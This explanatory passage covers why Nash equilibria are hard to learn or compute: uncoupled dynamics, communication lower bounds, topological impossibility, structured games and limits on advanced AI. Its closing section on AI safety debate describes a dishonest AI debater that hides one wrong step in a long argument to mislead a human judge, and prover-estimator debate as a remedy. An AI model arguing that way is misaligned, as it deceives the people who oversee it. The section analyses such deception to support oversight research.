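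The same reasoning applies to the other players, so none of them directly corrects its own small deviations. If all the points in a small cloud around the equilibrium converged to it at the required rate, the cloud's volume would shrink. But close to the equilibrium, the volume changes at a rate equal to the sum of the players' direct corrections, which is zero, so some of the points must move away.

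Uncoupled learning rules can reach correlated equilibria, and also Nash equilibria in special classes such as two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, only half seriously, a law of conservation of coordination, under which coordination must be in either the solution concept or the learning rule.

The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1, if one exists. For example, each player can repeat its action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. This is a form of exhaustive search. With fifty players and two actions each, it would take about 10¹⁵ rounds on average before two consecutive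 rounds matched.

### How much players must tell each other

Communication complexity shows whether a cleverer uncoupled rule could converge quickly. Suppose Alice and Bob each know only their own payoff table and exchange messages until they find an equilibrium. If each has N actions, a round of play reveals only about log N bits about each player's action. A rule that converged in a few rounds would therefore let them find an equilibrium by exchanging only a few bits, as Conitzer and Sandholm observed in 2004. So a lower bound on the number of bits gives a lower bound on the number of rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound applies to every uncoupled rule, even if the players randomise, remember everything and have unlimited computing power.

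Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some small fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium takes a number of bits that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. For n players with two actions each, the number grows exponentially with n, even if a small fraction of the players may play badly. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the two-player bound almost to N², so the players can do little better than send a whole payoff table. Weaker concepts need much less communication:

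| Approximate equilibrium with a fixed small error | Bits needed in an N × N game |
|---|---|
| Nash | Nearly N² |
| Correlated | At most about N log N |
| Coarse correlated | A fixed power of log N |

In Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof, Alice and Bob each hold part of an End-of-Line problem. Alice has long lists of bits, Bob has positions in those lists, and the bits at those positions determine the paths. A continuous function f encodes the paths so that their ends can be found from its approximate fixed points. In the game, each player chooses a point. Alice wants hers close to Bob's, and Bob wants his close to the value of f at Alice's point.

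Bob needs Alice's lists to calculate f, so the game also rewards him for announcing the list positions that matter near Alice's point, and rewards Alice for announcing the bits at those positions. In an approximate equilibrium, these announcements are almost always correct, so Bob can calculate f. The players' points are then close together and near a fixed point. If the players could find such an equilibrium with little communication, they could find the end of a path with little communication, which Babichenko and Rubinstein prove is impossible.

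These bounds do not apply to large errors. For example, Alice and Bob can find a 0.382-approximate equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in log N. The bounds also do not apply if both payoff tables are public, because each player could then calculate the same equilibrium without any messages. In that case, the obstacle is computation time, which is what PPAD-hardness concerns.

### Rules that know all the payoffs

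Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022; journal version 2023) that convergence can be impossible, in a certain sense, for continuous, deterministic and memoryless rules. This holds even if the rule uses every player's payoffs and unlimited computing power.

The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point flowed smoothly onto the loop, the flow would shrink the space of all strategy pairs onto it without tearing. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space has none. One cannot pull a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it for the same reason. Some starting points must therefore end up somewhere other than an equilibrium.

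More precisely, no such rule for this game has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run behaviour. Long-run behaviour here includes every point to which play can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges, so a rule fails if play can return in this way to any point that is not an equilibrium.

The theorem still allows convergence in the ordinary sense. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that a rule converges in every game if it picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it from any starting point. In the game with the loop, this rule fails only the stricter requirement, which treats the whole loop as a single destination. Almost all games have separate equilibria instead of a loop, and in those games the rule can meet the stricter requirement too. But for approximate equilibria, Milionis and colleagues extend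 their impossibility result to a range of games around the original one, so the result does not depend on an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

The straight-line rule is not a plausible model of learning, because the players need to know the equilibrium before they can head for it. Biggar and colleagues prove that even a single step is hard to calculate. If we knew the direction of movement at one point, we could search along that line for an equilibrium. In a two-player game, this search only requires solving quadratic inequalities in one variable, which is easy. An efficient way to calculate the direction would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

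Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is true of any rule that always converges and whose steps are easy to calculate. The conjecture is not obvious, because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. They prove a weaker version for rules with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step. Following such a rule is a kind of local search, so if one existed, PPAD would be contained in PLS and would equal CLS. Most researchers doubt that. They also show that a proof of the full conjecture would probably have to examine how the rule works, because querying it at chosen points may reveal nothing useful about the equilibria.

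### Settling for a weaker concept

Roughgarden does not think hardness is a reason to discard Nash equilibrium, but players may not need to reach one. No-regret learning leads them to correlated or coarse correlated equilibria.

However, predictions based on these weaker concepts are less specific. In the standards game, any lottery between (A, A) and (B, B) is a correlated equilibrium, so the concept can't be used to predict how often each firm will get its preferred standard.

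Biggar and colleagues propose a more radical alternative. They would define the outcome of a game as the long-run behaviour of one learning rule, the *replicator dynamic*, which is a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. This behaviour may be a cycle instead of a fixed point. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can describe all the possible long-run patterns. Even if they are right, the accuracy of the predictions will depend on whether players learn in roughly this way.

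### Are real games hard?

The games in the hardness proofs are built from gadgets that do arithmetic and "lawyers", players who each act for many clients, and few real markets look like that. Roughgarden considers this a legitimate objection, but wants those who raise it to specify what structure real games have and prove that it makes equilibria easy to compute. Results about random games are not enough, because the most popular random models give probability zero to the structured games that researchers usually study. Adding small random noise to the payoffs doesn't make every game easy either.

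Some realistic kinds of structure make equilibria easier to approximate. In an *anonymous game*, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, but not on who they are. Traffic and many markets are roughly like this. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found an algorithm that computes approximate equilibria of these games in polynomial time when the number of actions and the allowed error are fixed.

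Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair proved a result closer to a forecast of play for congestion games in which everyone has the same options. Players who are only trying to reduce their own costs reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, provided that one more user never increases the cost of a resource too sharply and that players switch only when they can cut their costs by at least some small percentage. When players have different options, finding this kind of equilibrium is PLS-hard.

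Hardness is therefore a strong argument against forecasting a Nash equilibrium in every game, but a weak one against forecasting it in games where simple learning rules quickly lead to an equilibrium. For games between these extremes, anyone who forecasts an equilibrium should be able to explain how the players would find it.

### More capable AI

An AI system running on a computer is an algorithm, so worst-case lower bounds apply to it however intelligent it is. If PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, no AI system can find an equilibrium of every two-player game in polynomial time. Someone trying to predict how two advanced systems will behave by calculating an equilibrium would face the same limit.

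This limit does not prevent a system from playing particular games extremely well. The system can exploit their structure, solve larger instances than people can, or beat its opponents without finding an equilibrium, as programs for poker and Stratego do. The limit also depends on a conjecture, and in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis.

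AI agents may also find it easier than people to share information. For a game with 1,000 actions per player, N² is only a million bits, which two programs can exchange almost instantly, though they may have reasons to lie about their payoffs. Copies of the same model may share conventions that help them coordinate. But when there are many players, or when each action is a complete plan for a long game, the communication needed can still be far too large.

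### Debate between AI systems

The difference between optimal and feasible play matters for an AI safety proposal called *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question too hard for a human judge to answer alone. Each tries to win, so debate is a two-player zero-sum game. Under optimal play, a judge limited to a polynomial amount of checking could get correct answers to any question in PSPACE. The debaters direct the judge to the points where they disagree, so the judge does not have to examine a whole argument.

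Real debaters may be unable to play optimally. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described one reason in 2020, the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. An optimal opponent would point to the mistake and win. A realistic opponent has to guess, with a 1% chance of being right. The opponent could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

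Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until the judge can assess what remains.

In the example, the estimator does not have to find the mistake. It can give each step a 0.99 probability of being correct, which fits an argument with one mistake in 100 steps. Suppose for simplicity that a prover who says "too low" scores 1 minus the estimate if the step is correct, and minus the estimate if it is wrong. A prover that cannot tell the steps apart gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01, so its expected score is zero. Saying "too high" is no better. To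 do better, the prover would have to know more about individual steps than the estimator does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's, so it does not need to play optimally.

The main assumption is *stability*, which protects honest provers from obstructive estimators. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument are correct, but the estimator gives each a probability of only 0.99. If mistakes were independent, the whole argument would have a 37% chance of being sound. The prover can object to any of the estimates, but each is wrong by only 0.01, which is too little to settle the debate reliably. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on such small changes in probability. A conclusion with several independent lines of support may meet this condition,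 but a long chain of steps that must all be correct does not.

The judge also has to assess the final, simplest claims correctly. The theorem shows that efficient honest strategies exist, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. It is also unclear how many of the questions people would want AI to help with have stable arguments.
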